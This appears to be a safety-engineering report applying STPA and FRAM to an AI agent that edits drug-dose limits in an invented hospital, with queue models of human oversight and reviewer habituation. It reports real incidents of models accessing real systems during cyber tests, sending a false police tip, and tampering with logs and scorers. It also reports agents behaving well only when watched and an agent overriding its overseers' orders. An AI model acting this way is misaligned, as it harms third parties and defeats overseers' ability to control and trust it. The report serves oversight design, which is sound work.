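Researchers have studied over-acceptance for longer than they have studied AI agents. Lou and colleagues summarise earlier work on AI advice, which documents both automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation, and an aversion to AI that leads people to reject good advice. These correspond roughly to misuse and disuse at the fictional airport. Lou and colleagues add that opaque recommendations and mental overload can make people worse at catching errors.

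Some measures appear to help. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), also cited by Lindley and colleagues, studied cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. These can reduce over-reliance in decisions made with AI, but they add to the work of using the system. It isn't obvious that the result carries over to the hospital. Judging a single piece of advice is different from approving the twentieth step of a task that the agent has planned itself, when the engineer has seen only some of the earlier nineteen. (The effect of long queues and months of routine approvals is a problem in its own right.)

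Developers also have more than one chance to notice a problem. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) distinguish four forms of oversight in software development with agents: setting limits beforehand, planning together, watching the work in progress, and reviewing it afterwards. These seem suited to different misreadings. Planning together can reveal that the engineer and the agent mean different tables. A later review can correct a belief about what the agent did, but doctors may already have had an hour in which they could order 500 mg of drug C. An analyst should therefore record whether each piece of feedback arrives and when in the task it does.

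#### Whether explanations help

Lindley and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues, note that explanations can give people a better idea of how an AI system behaves and where it goes wrong. But according to Lou and colleagues, explanations help people understand a system more than they help them predict what it will do next. Explanations also tend to cover a single moment, while an agent's plan keeps changing afterward.

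An agent may write its explanation the same way it writes everything else. A fluent reason for the 500 mg limit would reassure the engineer whether or not it reflected anything that had influenced the agent. This would fit Carlucci and colleagues' untested suspicion that reviewers tend to confirm a stated intention.

None of this settles whether an agent's explanation makes an engineer more likely to catch a bad change, but an experiment could. Engineers would all review the same set of changes, some of them wrong, but only half of the engineers would see the agent's explanations. The important measure would be how many wrong changes each group approved. Engineers' ratings of how well they understood the agent could not replace this measure, because a misleading explanation could raise those ratings too.

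#### Why it acted, and what it will do next

People could plausibly misread an agent's reasons or its next step, but the evidence that they do is mostly indirect. The Asiana analysis describes a trained pilot who wrongly predicted what an automatic system would do, and the parking study identifies ways drivers could make the same mistake. Both concern machines with fixed rules. An agent that revises its plan should be harder to predict, but this is an inference from how agents work, not a measurement of how well people predict them.

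Misreadings of an agent's reasons are harder still to study, because a researcher needs to know the agent's actual reason before judging whether somebody got it wrong, and can't use the agent's own explanation as the standard. A hazard analysis can partly avoid this problem. The engineer can see that the proposed 500 mg limit is above the approved maximum, and that the change would go into the live table, without knowing why the agent proposed it. Where a safe decision can rest on facts like these, the hospital should not make that decision depend on the engineer's reading of the agent's intentions.

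## Finding why an AI agent misreads its task or its authority

The engineer approved the 500 mg limit for drug C, believing that the agent was working on the test copy. The agent may have had the same false belief. Analysts use France's extension to ask which beliefs made an action look right to a person and where those beliefs came from, and they can ask the same questions about the agent.

Here, "belief" means only that the agent's actions and written reasoning fit one state of affairs and not another. It implies nothing about whether the agent has experiences.

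### Five sources of the agent's beliefs

An agent's process model draws on its instructions, the conversation so far, the output of its tools, any memory it keeps between sessions, and its training.

| Source | How it goes wrong | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They leave a case open, or contain a false statement about the surroundings | The task is to "check that new limits take effect", with no mention of which table |
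| Conversation | An old message seems to apply after its occasion has passed, or a message that still applies drops out | On Monday the engineer wrote "go ahead, no need to ask" about one batch, and on Thursday the agent treats this as standing permission |
| Tool output | An error or a partial result passes for success | The software answers "request received" and then rejects the change, but the agent reports the limit as corrected |
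| Memory | A note outlives the facts it records | A saved note says that connection 2 leads to the test copy, but since last week's maintenance it has led to the live table |
| Training | A default from training fills a gap where it does not fit | The guidance gives the unit only in a footnote, and the agent writes milligrams where the committee meant micrograms |

The same false belief can have different causes. The agent could mistake the live table for the test copy because its task didn't name a table, because the morning's message about the test copy is still in the chat, or because both tables return data in the same format. It could also be relying on the old note about connection 2, or on training in which nearly every system it worked on was an exercise. Naming the table in the task would fix only the first of these causes.

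Permissions are especially easy to misread in a conversation, because a message like "go ahead, no need to ask" lacks the date and scope of a signed approval form. The agent has to infer both from the surrounding messages. It can assume too much permission, but it can also assume too little and keep asking about changes the engineer has already approved, which leaves wrong limits in force while it waits.

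Accurate tool output can still mislead an agent that is wrong about how the system behaves. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. A driver who wrongly expects the parking system to brake makes the same kind of mistake.

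The analyst can search systematically by taking each belief the agent needs, according to the control structure, and asking which source supplies it and what would correct it if it were wrong. When the agent drafts a change, it relies on a copy of the table from the start of the task, which may be out of date an hour later. When it applies the change, it needs to know that the engineer has approved that exact change, and it can learn this only from the conversation. If it is wrong about the approval, nothing in the design will correct it, because the software accepts the agent's changes whether or not the engineer has approved them.

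Training is the hardest source of a misreading to examine. The analyst can read the instructions, the chat, the tool logs and the saved notes, but can only infer a default learned in training from what the agent does.

### Assumptions of STPA that agents strain

Traditional hazard analysis does well under conditions such as deterministic behaviour and stable objectives, but some of these conditions often do not hold for AI. Barrett and colleagues, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat this as a reason to use STPA instead, but some of these conditions matter to STPA too.

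Analysts cannot inspect a language model's decision rule, but Barrett and colleagues fairly reply that they cannot inspect a person's either, and STPA has always included people. This suggests treating an agent much as France treats a pilot, by working from the information that reached it. But analysts know from research and their own experience how people tend to go wrong, and they know much less about how agents do. Barrett and colleagues also concede that AI may differ in kind from people in its speed, how hard it pursues a goal, and how widely it could deceive.

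An agent can also respond to the same input with different actions. This matters little when the analyst is listing unsafe actions, because the worst-case rule includes anything the agent might do. It matters more when someone wants to remove an action from the list, because tests can miss a rare error. An agent that misreads its permission in one run out of a hundred will pass twenty independent tests in a row about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20).

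A model update can replace the controller without changing the control diagram. If the agent's permissions have not changed, the losses, the hazards and the list of what the agent can do should still hold after the update, but a judgement such as "the agent asks when the guidance is ambiguous" may not. The hospital should record which model, standing instructions and tools each such judgement refers to, and check it again when any of them changes. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, recommend regular audits and formal management of changes because control tends to degrade before anything visibly goes wrong.

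The most serious difficulty is that an agent may pursue an aim nobody gave it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In outer misalignment, the designers want one thing but reward another in training, and their tests do not detect the difference. For example, the hospital's supplier might want a table that matches the guidance but reward the agent for reporting no remaining differences. The two goals coincide until the agent leaves a difference out of its report. In inner misalignment, the reward is right, but training still produces a model that pursues something else.

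Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" to describe a model acting against a user's instructions from a motive of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In Anthropic's earlier work, models took harmful actions of this kind, including blackmail, in constructed scenarios. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

STPA can cover such cases, since a controller can have correct beliefs and still choose an unsafe action. But an agent with its own aim might behave well whenever it expects to be checked, and good test results would then be weak evidence that it is safe. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the intended aims, and that its usefulness for AI far more capable than people is an open question. They add that if no effective control structure is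 possible for such a system, trying to draw one could at least show designers that they should not build it.

### Prompts for finding loss of control

To help analysts find causes specific to AI, Barrett and colleagues asked how an AI could contribute to a loss of control at each part of the control loop. In their loop, a human controller oversees a process that contains the AI. The hospital examples in the table apply their prompts to the engineer's oversight of the agent.

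| Part of the loop | What to look for | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The person's decision rule | Limits on the AI are missing, inadequate, too slow to apply or relaxed too soon, or people depend on the AI too much to act | After a faulty change nobody suspends the agent, because no one else has time to update the table |
| The person's process model | The person is wrong about the AI's aims, its abilities, its awareness of its situation or how it has changed | The engineer assumes that the new version handles footnotes as the old one did |
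| The process containing the AI | The AI does not carry out a command because it judges the command unsafe, serves only some of the intended goals, ranks them differently or has others | The engineer orders a limit lowered, and the agent leaves it because it gives more weight to avoiding blocked orders |
| Commands and feedback in transit | They are late, missing or wrong, or the AI treats the controller as an impostor | The agent ignores an order from the incoming engineer, whose account it does not recognise |

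The prompts fill a table that traces each hazard back to the AI characteristic behind it, such as deception or dependency. Barrett and colleagues also give the reverse order, from characteristic to hazard, which they think will suit people who work on regulation.

The worked example is an invented intelligence agency with legal access to the chats of several terrorism suspects. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and an intelligence officer acts on the flags. Overseers can update the agent, change the terms it looks for or take it out of operation. They get feedback from samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and from other intelligence about threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat.

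In one scenario, the overseers order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The agent learns that this would swamp the officers with false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The overseers may then force the change through, which makes it more likely that a real threat goes unnoticed. The agent understands its task better than its overseers do, but it has misread its authority, because nobody gave it the right to veto their orders. Disobeying also keeps the overseers from learning the agent's reason. A safer design would let the agent object and leave the decision to the overseers.

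In another scenario, training has led the agent to value privacy so highly that it does not flag chats when a flag would identify the people in them. The overseers don't know that it ranks its goals this way.

The agent may also know how the overseers choose their samples, and behave correctly only in the chats it expects them to see. The samples would then mislead the overseers, yet they could still pass the test for independent feedback used so far in the hospital's analysis, because the agent neither writes nor selects them and may be unable to alter them. The hospital should therefore also require that the agent cannot predict which of its changes somebody will check.

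Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply to this case, and many rows of the general table fitted it. But they were applying their own framework to their own example, and they did not compare the framework with others. In one unsafe control action, they also made the beginner's mistake of giving a belief as the context, writing that the overseer "believes the AI agent is safe for use" and reinstates it. It would be better to write that the overseer reinstates the agent when it still misses threats.

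The framework covers only systems already in operation, in which people are the controllers and the AI is part of the controlled process. Barrett and colleagues leave out interactions among several agents, AI controllers, people who use AI to help them control something, layers of management, and malicious people. The prompts therefore apply to the engineer's loop with the agent but not to the agent's loop with the prescribing software.

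An analyst could reuse the process-model prompts with the agent as the controller, asking what the agent misjudges about the table, the engineer and its own permissions. This goes beyond what the paper demonstrates. The paper's definition would also need widening, because it derives an AI controller's understanding from training alone, while the hospital's agent also acts on the day's chat and on what its tools return.

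### Tests on systems that turned out to be real

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find secret information on a simulated network, and involved environments from an outside firm, Irregular.

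| Party | Belief | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at Anthropic and Irregular | The tests had no internet access | Checking every connection beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the runs |
| The models | Whatever they could reach was part of the exercise | A true statement about internet access, or a list of the systems in scope |
| The affected organisations | Nothing unusual was happening (true of the two that Anthropic had reached by then) | Detecting the activity themselves |

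The false belief started with a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Anthropic passed it on to the models by writing in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. In the hospital, the engineer and the agent could share a false belief about the test copy in the same way. If either asked the other, the answer would be honest but wrong. They would need information from another source, such as the software displaying the name of the table it is about to change.

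The three models differed in what they did when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the runs, all affecting the same organisation. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' date was in 2026, and never revisited that conclusion.
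- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had gained access.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Staff at either company could have stopped the runs if they had been watching, and they probably had time, since the sessions involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but it runs these tests without them to measure what a model can do. With neither staff watching nor safeguards in place, stopping was left to the models, and only the research model stopped.

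Feedback after the event was slow too. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the July review missed. That review relied on a search by AI agents, and staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

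### Misunderstanding, poor specification or disregard

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described a failure of operational security but added two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. A better test environment would not fix either alignment issue.

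An agent that crosses a limit may have misunderstood its situation, followed a specification that left out the limit, or known about the limit and ignored it. For example, the hospital's agent would cross a limit by applying a change that the engineer had not approved.

| Explanation | What happened | What should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent thought Monday's "go ahead" covered Thursday's change | Telling it that the approval has expired |
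| Poor specification | The procedure requires approval for adult limits, and this limit was for infants | Extending the rule to every limit |
| Deliberate disregard | The agent noted that the change needed approval and applied it because the engineer was slow to answer | More information would not help, because it already had the facts and the rule |

The last column suggests an experiment. The hospital could recreate the situation on the test copy, correct only the false belief in one set of runs and only the rule in another, and compare both with unchanged runs. Each set needs many runs because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent still applies unapproved changes when it has both the facts and the rule, disregard becomes the most likely explanation.

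However, an agent that recognises the experiment may behave better than it would at work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a separate incident in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

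The records of the original event also show whether the limit was in the text available to the agent when it acted. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks on web pages. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The failure was mainly poor specification, though that doesn't explain why the model invented a witness. Search Engine Journal reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

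The agent's written reasoning is useful but harder to interpret. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 kept going because it assumed the real systems were part of the challenge, but describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. The other two could be cases of disregard rather than misreading. Mythos 5 is a harder case because it considered the correct explanation and then argued itself out of it. An experimenter could give a model the same ambiguous signs in two tasks, one it would have to abandon if the system was real and one it could finish either way. If the model concluded that the system was simulated much more often in the first task, its conclusion would depend on what allowed it to finish, and would not be an ordinary mistake.

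Some refusals are ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. An agent may do this because it disregards the restriction or because it mistakes the refusal for a technical fault. If the prescribing software rejects a change, its message should make clear whether a fault or a rule caused the rejection. There are fewer innocent explanations when an agent works around a clearly stated rule.

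Concealment is stronger evidence of disregard, because an agent that thinks it is doing what people want has little reason to hide its work. For example, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days' work at OpenAI by two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, reports that the agents spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheats and even tried to tamper with logs. A misunderstanding about where the test ended would not explain these attempts to cheat and alter the logs.

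Investigators also cannot assume the records are authentic. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The hospital would need to compare the agent's transcript with the independent change log.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to go further and establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it took active steps to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The hospital could do some of this work itself, but only the agent's developer could trace the behaviour to training.

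Until the hospital knows which explanation is right, the analyst should keep all three as separate loss scenarios. Rewording the agent's instructions might deal with a misunderstanding or a gap in the rules, but would do little if the agent disregarded the rules. If the software refused every change without a matching approval, it would block the change in all three cases.

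## Checking whether people can step in on time, now and after months of use

The hospital's software does not yet block unapproved changes, so a faulty limit can still reach the live table. Someone then has to correct it before a patient receives the wrong dose. An engineer who understands what the agent has done and chooses the right response can still act too late, and an engineer who is fast enough now may become too slow after a year of routine approvals.

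### The timing test

Five things have to happen between a fault and its correction:

1. Detection: a sign of the fault reaches the person who can act on it.
2. Waiting: the sign sits there until that person gets to it.
3. Reading: the person works out what it means.
4. Decision: the person chooses what to do.
5. Effect: the command reaches the system and removes the hazard.

Together, these must take less time than the hazard needs to become a loss.

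The hospital figures below are invented. Suppose a faulty limit goes live and the first patient could receive an overdose 20 minutes later. The change takes 2 minutes to appear in the log. After reading the entry, the engineer needs 2 minutes to decide what to do and 3 to undo the change, including cancelling any orders the software has accepted in the meantime. That leaves 13 minutes for the engineer to get to the entry and read it.

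The 20 minutes should be the shortest plausible time, under STPA's worst-case rule. A test based on a typical night, when nobody orders the drug for hours, would leave out the patients most at risk.

### The engineer as a queue

So far, the hospital has no procedure for when the engineer should read the change log. Suppose it puts every logged change on the same list as the agent's requests for approval, and the engineer works through the list in order. How long an item waits then depends on how many are ahead of it.

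The simplest model of this is a single-server queue, with the engineer as the server. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the engineer completes an average of μ reviews an hour when always busy. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. A request spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours waiting and being reviewed.

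If a review takes 6 minutes on average, μ is 10 an hour. With five requests an hour, the mean time is 1/(10 − 5) of an hour, or 12 minutes. Adding the other 7 minutes gives a total of 19 minutes, which passes the test by a minute. With eight requests an hour, the mean rises to 30 minutes and the total to 37, which fails. The engineer would still be free for a fifth of the shift, so a manager looking at workload alone might see no problem.

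But the test should use the chance of a late correction rather than the mean time, because a single late correction can harm a patient. In this model, the chance that waiting and reading take longer than a time *t* is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*). At five requests an hour, the chance that they take longer than 13 minutes is e^(−13/12), or about 34%. The arrangement that passed on average would therefore be too late for about one faulty change in three.

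| Requests an hour | Share of the engineer's time | Mean waiting and reading | Mean total | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 34% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 37 minutes | 65% |

Even with an empty list, the engineer is too late 11% of the time, because some reviews take more than 13 minutes. Sending fewer requests can't bring that figure below 11%. To get it down to 5% at five requests an hour, the engineer would have to average a little over three minutes per review, and might then miss more faults.

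The percentages are also correct only if the engineer recognises every faulty limit they read. If the engineer misses some, the hospital corrects fewer than 66% of faults in time at five requests an hour.

### What the queue model assumes

The formula holds only if requests arrive independently at a steady rate, the engineer handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and nothing else takes the engineer away. It also leaves out how the 5 minutes spent deciding and undoing delay other requests in the queue, which is reasonable only while faults are rare.

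Some of these assumptions are clearly wrong for an agent. If the committee revises forty limits and the agent submits all forty changes at once, the engineer will reach the end of the list about four hours later, even though the average for that day could still be five requests an hour. An on-call engineer may also be asleep or repairing something else.

The exponential distribution is mainly a convenience. *Basic Queueing Theory* (Sztrik, 2016) calls the assumption artificial because such distributions are not very common in practice, but says the resulting formulas make trends easy to predict. So the hospital can rely more on the finding that delays grow steeply as the engineer gets busier than on the figure of 34%.

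The mean wait depends heavily on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that allows any distribution of review times, in which the mean wait is the product of a congestion factor, a variability factor and the mean review time. In the hospital with five requests an hour, if every review took exactly 6 minutes, waiting and reading together would average 9 minutes instead of 12. If the mean stayed at 6 minutes but the variance were four times the square of the mean, they would average 21 minutes, and the arrangement would fail even on average.

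AI can create this sort of variability. Bartolucci and Vivo model work in which an AI drafts, a person checks the draft, and errors the person misses need long repairs later. In their numerical example, AI reduces the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. But tasks wait longer than they would under manual work unless at least about 0.76 arrive per hour, which is close to the most the manual system can handle. The hospital should therefore count the time its engineer spends repairing old changes as well as the time spent reviewing new ones.

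Their model also gives a reason to doubt the assumption that review time does not depend on the length of the queue. Each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm from a missed error will check less when the queue is long. In another numerical example, as risky drafts become more common, the error probability below which the reviewer lets a draft through unread rises from about 11% to 33%. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result mathematically for an idealised reviewer and did not observe anyone doing it. But if engineers do behave this way, the hospital's response times could look good because nobody is reading the changes properly.

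The hospital can also change the queue. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models the cases an agent refers to people as a queue with several operators. This makes having a human in the loop "a measurable property of the queueing system", which designers partly control by choosing which cases to refer. If cases arrive faster than the operators can handle them, the expected wait grows without limit. In that case, *SARC* recommends adding operators, changing the referral rule, blocking that class of action or denying requests by default.

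At eight requests an hour, adding a second engineer to the same list would cut the mean time for waiting and reading from 30 minutes to about 7, and the chance of being too late from 65% to about 16%. But two engineers and the agent could then all undo "the last change", so the hospital would need to decide who undoes changes before adding anyone.

### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues identify a similar timing problem in the STPA part of their study. Their model of an AI company has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The oversight team can kill a running instance of the agent. One unsafe control action is giving this command too late, after the agent has produced dangerous or harmful output.

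"Hazard Analysis of Human-AI Collaboration" highlights two scenarios in which a team could fail to stop an agent in time. In the first, called procedural delay, the team correctly sees that it must stop the agent, but the company takes so long to decide that stopping it no longer helps. In the second, the relevant signal exists but is delayed, queued or lost before it reaches the team. In the timing test, procedural delay lengthens the decision, while delayed feedback lengthens detection or waiting. If a hospital's engineer had to get two managers to agree before undoing a change, a faster alarm would not shorten the time needed to get their agreement.

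Their full list adds a scenario in which other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output by the time the command arrives. The command works but does not recall that output, so the hospital's 3 minutes for undoing a change have to include cancelling orders.

Carlucci and colleagues also list a general timing hazard, in which the agent works faster than the oversight process can detect problems and intervene. The matching constraint requires the "detection and intervention latency" to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity" for any safety-relevant action. This compares a duration with a speed, so a team would have to turn it into time limits before testing it. A further constraint is easier to use. If oversight falls behind, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up.

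However, their analysis links the late stop command to excessive permissions, missing verification and safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities, but not to this timing hazard. Someone tracing the hazard back to the actions that lead to it would therefore not find the late stop command.

Reacting too quickly can also be unsafe. The same list includes killing the agent before it is clear that anything is wrong. An abrupt stop can leave an operation, such as a change to forty limits, half finished, and a false alarm can make people less willing to act on the next alarm.

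The time pressure eases if the machine stops itself before calling a person, which *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI agents, argues is sometimes the safest design. The prescribing software could, for example, suspend any limit that rises more than tenfold and block orders for that drug until the engineer has reviewed the limit. The engineer's delay would then no longer expose anyone to an overdose [H-1], but it could keep a patient from getting a necessary drug [H-2].

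That hazard has its own time limit. If the drug is an antibiotic that a patient with sepsis needs within an hour, the same 7 minutes for everything else leaves 53 minutes for waiting and reading. At five requests an hour, waiting and reading would take longer than that about 1% of the time, and at eight, about 17%. The hospital has to run the test for each hazard, because the same engineer with the same list can be fast enough for one and too slow for another.

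### How ordinary variation adds up

The timing test describes the hospital as it is today. Over the following months, the number of requests, the length of the reviews and the engineer's habits will change, perhaps without anyone making a decision that looks unsafe.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is designed for changes of this kind. According to Patriarca (2020), its development began around 2000 and led to a first description in 2004, under the name Functional Resonance Accident Model. Its creator, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, bases it on the principle that failures and successes have the same origin. People constantly make small adjustments to get their work done, which usually helps, but sometimes several adjustments combine in a way that nobody expected.

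An analyst using FRAM starts with a list of functions, the activities that make up the work, rather than a hierarchy of controllers. The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects. The *FRAM Handbook* (2018) says that the method makes no assumptions about how the system is organised or what causes what.

| Aspect | Meaning | Reviewing a change in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The agent's request |
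| Output | The result | An approval or a refusal |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The engineer has taken over the shift |
| Resource | What it uses up | The engineer's time and attention |
| Control | What regulates how people do it | The approval procedure and the dosing guidance |
| Time | Time limits | The change must be live when the guidance takes effect |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other, such as its input or resource. For example, the agent's draft is an input to the review, and the staff rota provides the review's resource. *Introduction to FRAM*, on the method's website, describes the remaining steps. The analyst checks that the model is complete, estimates how much each function's output normally varies, looks for variations that could reinforce one another, and finds ways to monitor or dampen them.

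Suppose that in one week the committee publishes a slightly larger revision than usual, the agent writes slightly longer descriptions, and the engineer covers extra shifts for a colleague on holiday. The engineer now has more to read and less time to read it, and starts approving changes after reading only the first paragraph. The STPA analysis already lists the approval of a faulty change as E-2. FRAM helps explain how ordinary variations like these can lead to it.

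### Four ways for oversight to weaken

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same AI company. They modelled four operational functions (developing software with an agent, generating and running code, integrating it into the codebase, and monitoring the agent) and two background functions (providing infrastructure and setting policies). They then asked what would happen if several functions were at the looser end of their acceptable range at once, and identified four patterns.

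In the first pattern, several controls loosen together. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each adjustment makes sense on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and growing trust in the agent, so they all reduce safety. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of faults. One fault in a thousand then gets past all three. If each check loosens until it misses 30% of faults, that rises to 27 in a thousand. If the checks also come to miss the same faults, it could approach 300 in a thousand.

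In another pattern, the company replaces the model and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the controls still suit the old agent. The hospital's engineers may have learned to check footnotes because the old agent overlooked them, while the new one reads footnotes well but confuses units. The hospital would also have to repeat the timing test, because the 6-minute average for reviews was measured with the old agent.

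The agent's work can also become the standard people use to judge its later work. The coding agent writes code, the company adds it to the codebase, and the agent reads that codebase before its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgements, including any systematic errors. In the hospital, an engineer might check a new limit by comparing it with the limits for similar drugs. Once the agent has written most of those, a habit such as rounding up would look normal. Comparing each limit with the committee's guidance would avoid this but take longer.

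The last pattern is that reviewers tend to confirm the agent's explanation. Carlucci and colleagues add that this does not depend on time pressure, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account. If they are right, giving the hospital's engineer more time would improve the timing test result but would not make the review more independent.

Nobody has observed these four patterns at an AI company. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, preferably by watching them, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how the work is supposed to be done. They say only the developers have the data to confirm whether controls are drifting together or how strongly explanations influence reviewers. They used a language model to suggest patterns, and discarded some that were unrealistic or described ordinary software quality problems.

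FRAM does not fit agents perfectly. It normally assumes that technology varies little, and Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption. It also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately exploits a tired reviewer. The analyst would have to consider that case separately.

### What reviewers did over seven months

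Some evidence from real work suggests that approval gets easier with time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied public software projects in which AI agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they become part of the code. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these requests, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

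| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over that period, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

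Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best. Approval rose much more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and the size of the changes stayed about the same. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

But the agents were updated during the period, so their code may have improved, and the study did not directly measure its quality. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have kept inspecting as closely, and they treat comments as a sign of inspection. However, a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to say about it. Experienced reviewers might also have learned to give agents more suitable tasks, which would raise approval rates even if scrutiny stayed the same. The study is therefore good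 evidence that people approve more over time, but weaker evidence that they check less.

The longer delays may come from a growing backlog. But the link between delay and approval was weak and not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that backlogs cause approvals and gives little support to Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction about congested reviewers. A 13-hour delay would be dangerous for a fault that is already live, as in the hospital's timing test, but not necessarily for a proposal that is not yet in use.

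People who use agents directly also seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and users give it more autonomy over time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may be replacing advance approval with intervention during the work. This is not necessarily worse, but it makes timing more important, because a late interruption may be useless, whereas a late approval only delays the agent.

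Supervisors might also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of AI weakens the critical thinking and alertness that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to step in. An engineer who has not calculated a dose limit by hand in a year might take longer than 2 minutes to decide whether one is wrong.

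This is plausible, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that applying Bainbridge's idea to the oversight of software agents rests on analogy, not measurement. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss in other uses of AI and early findings on coding agents, but their position paper presents no new data. The hospital should treat skill loss as a scenario to check for, without assuming it will happen to every engineer.

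### Repeating the test

Any of these changes could make earlier results out of date, so the hospital needs to keep measuring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking several measures of how reviews are going. Carlucci and colleagues suggest other measures for AI companies, including the number and age of exceptions to permissions. The table applies some of these measures to the hospital.

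| Measure | What a change could mean | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest request | The engineer is falling behind | It also falls if the engineer stops reading |
| Time spent on each review | The engineer is skimming, or the agent's requests are harder to follow | A request can be open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Share of changes approved | The engineer trusts the agent more | The agent may deserve it |
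| Number and age of exceptions | Temporary permissions have become permanent | Some exceptions are harmless |
| Share of planted errors caught | The engineer's scrutiny has changed | The engineer may learn to recognise planted errors |

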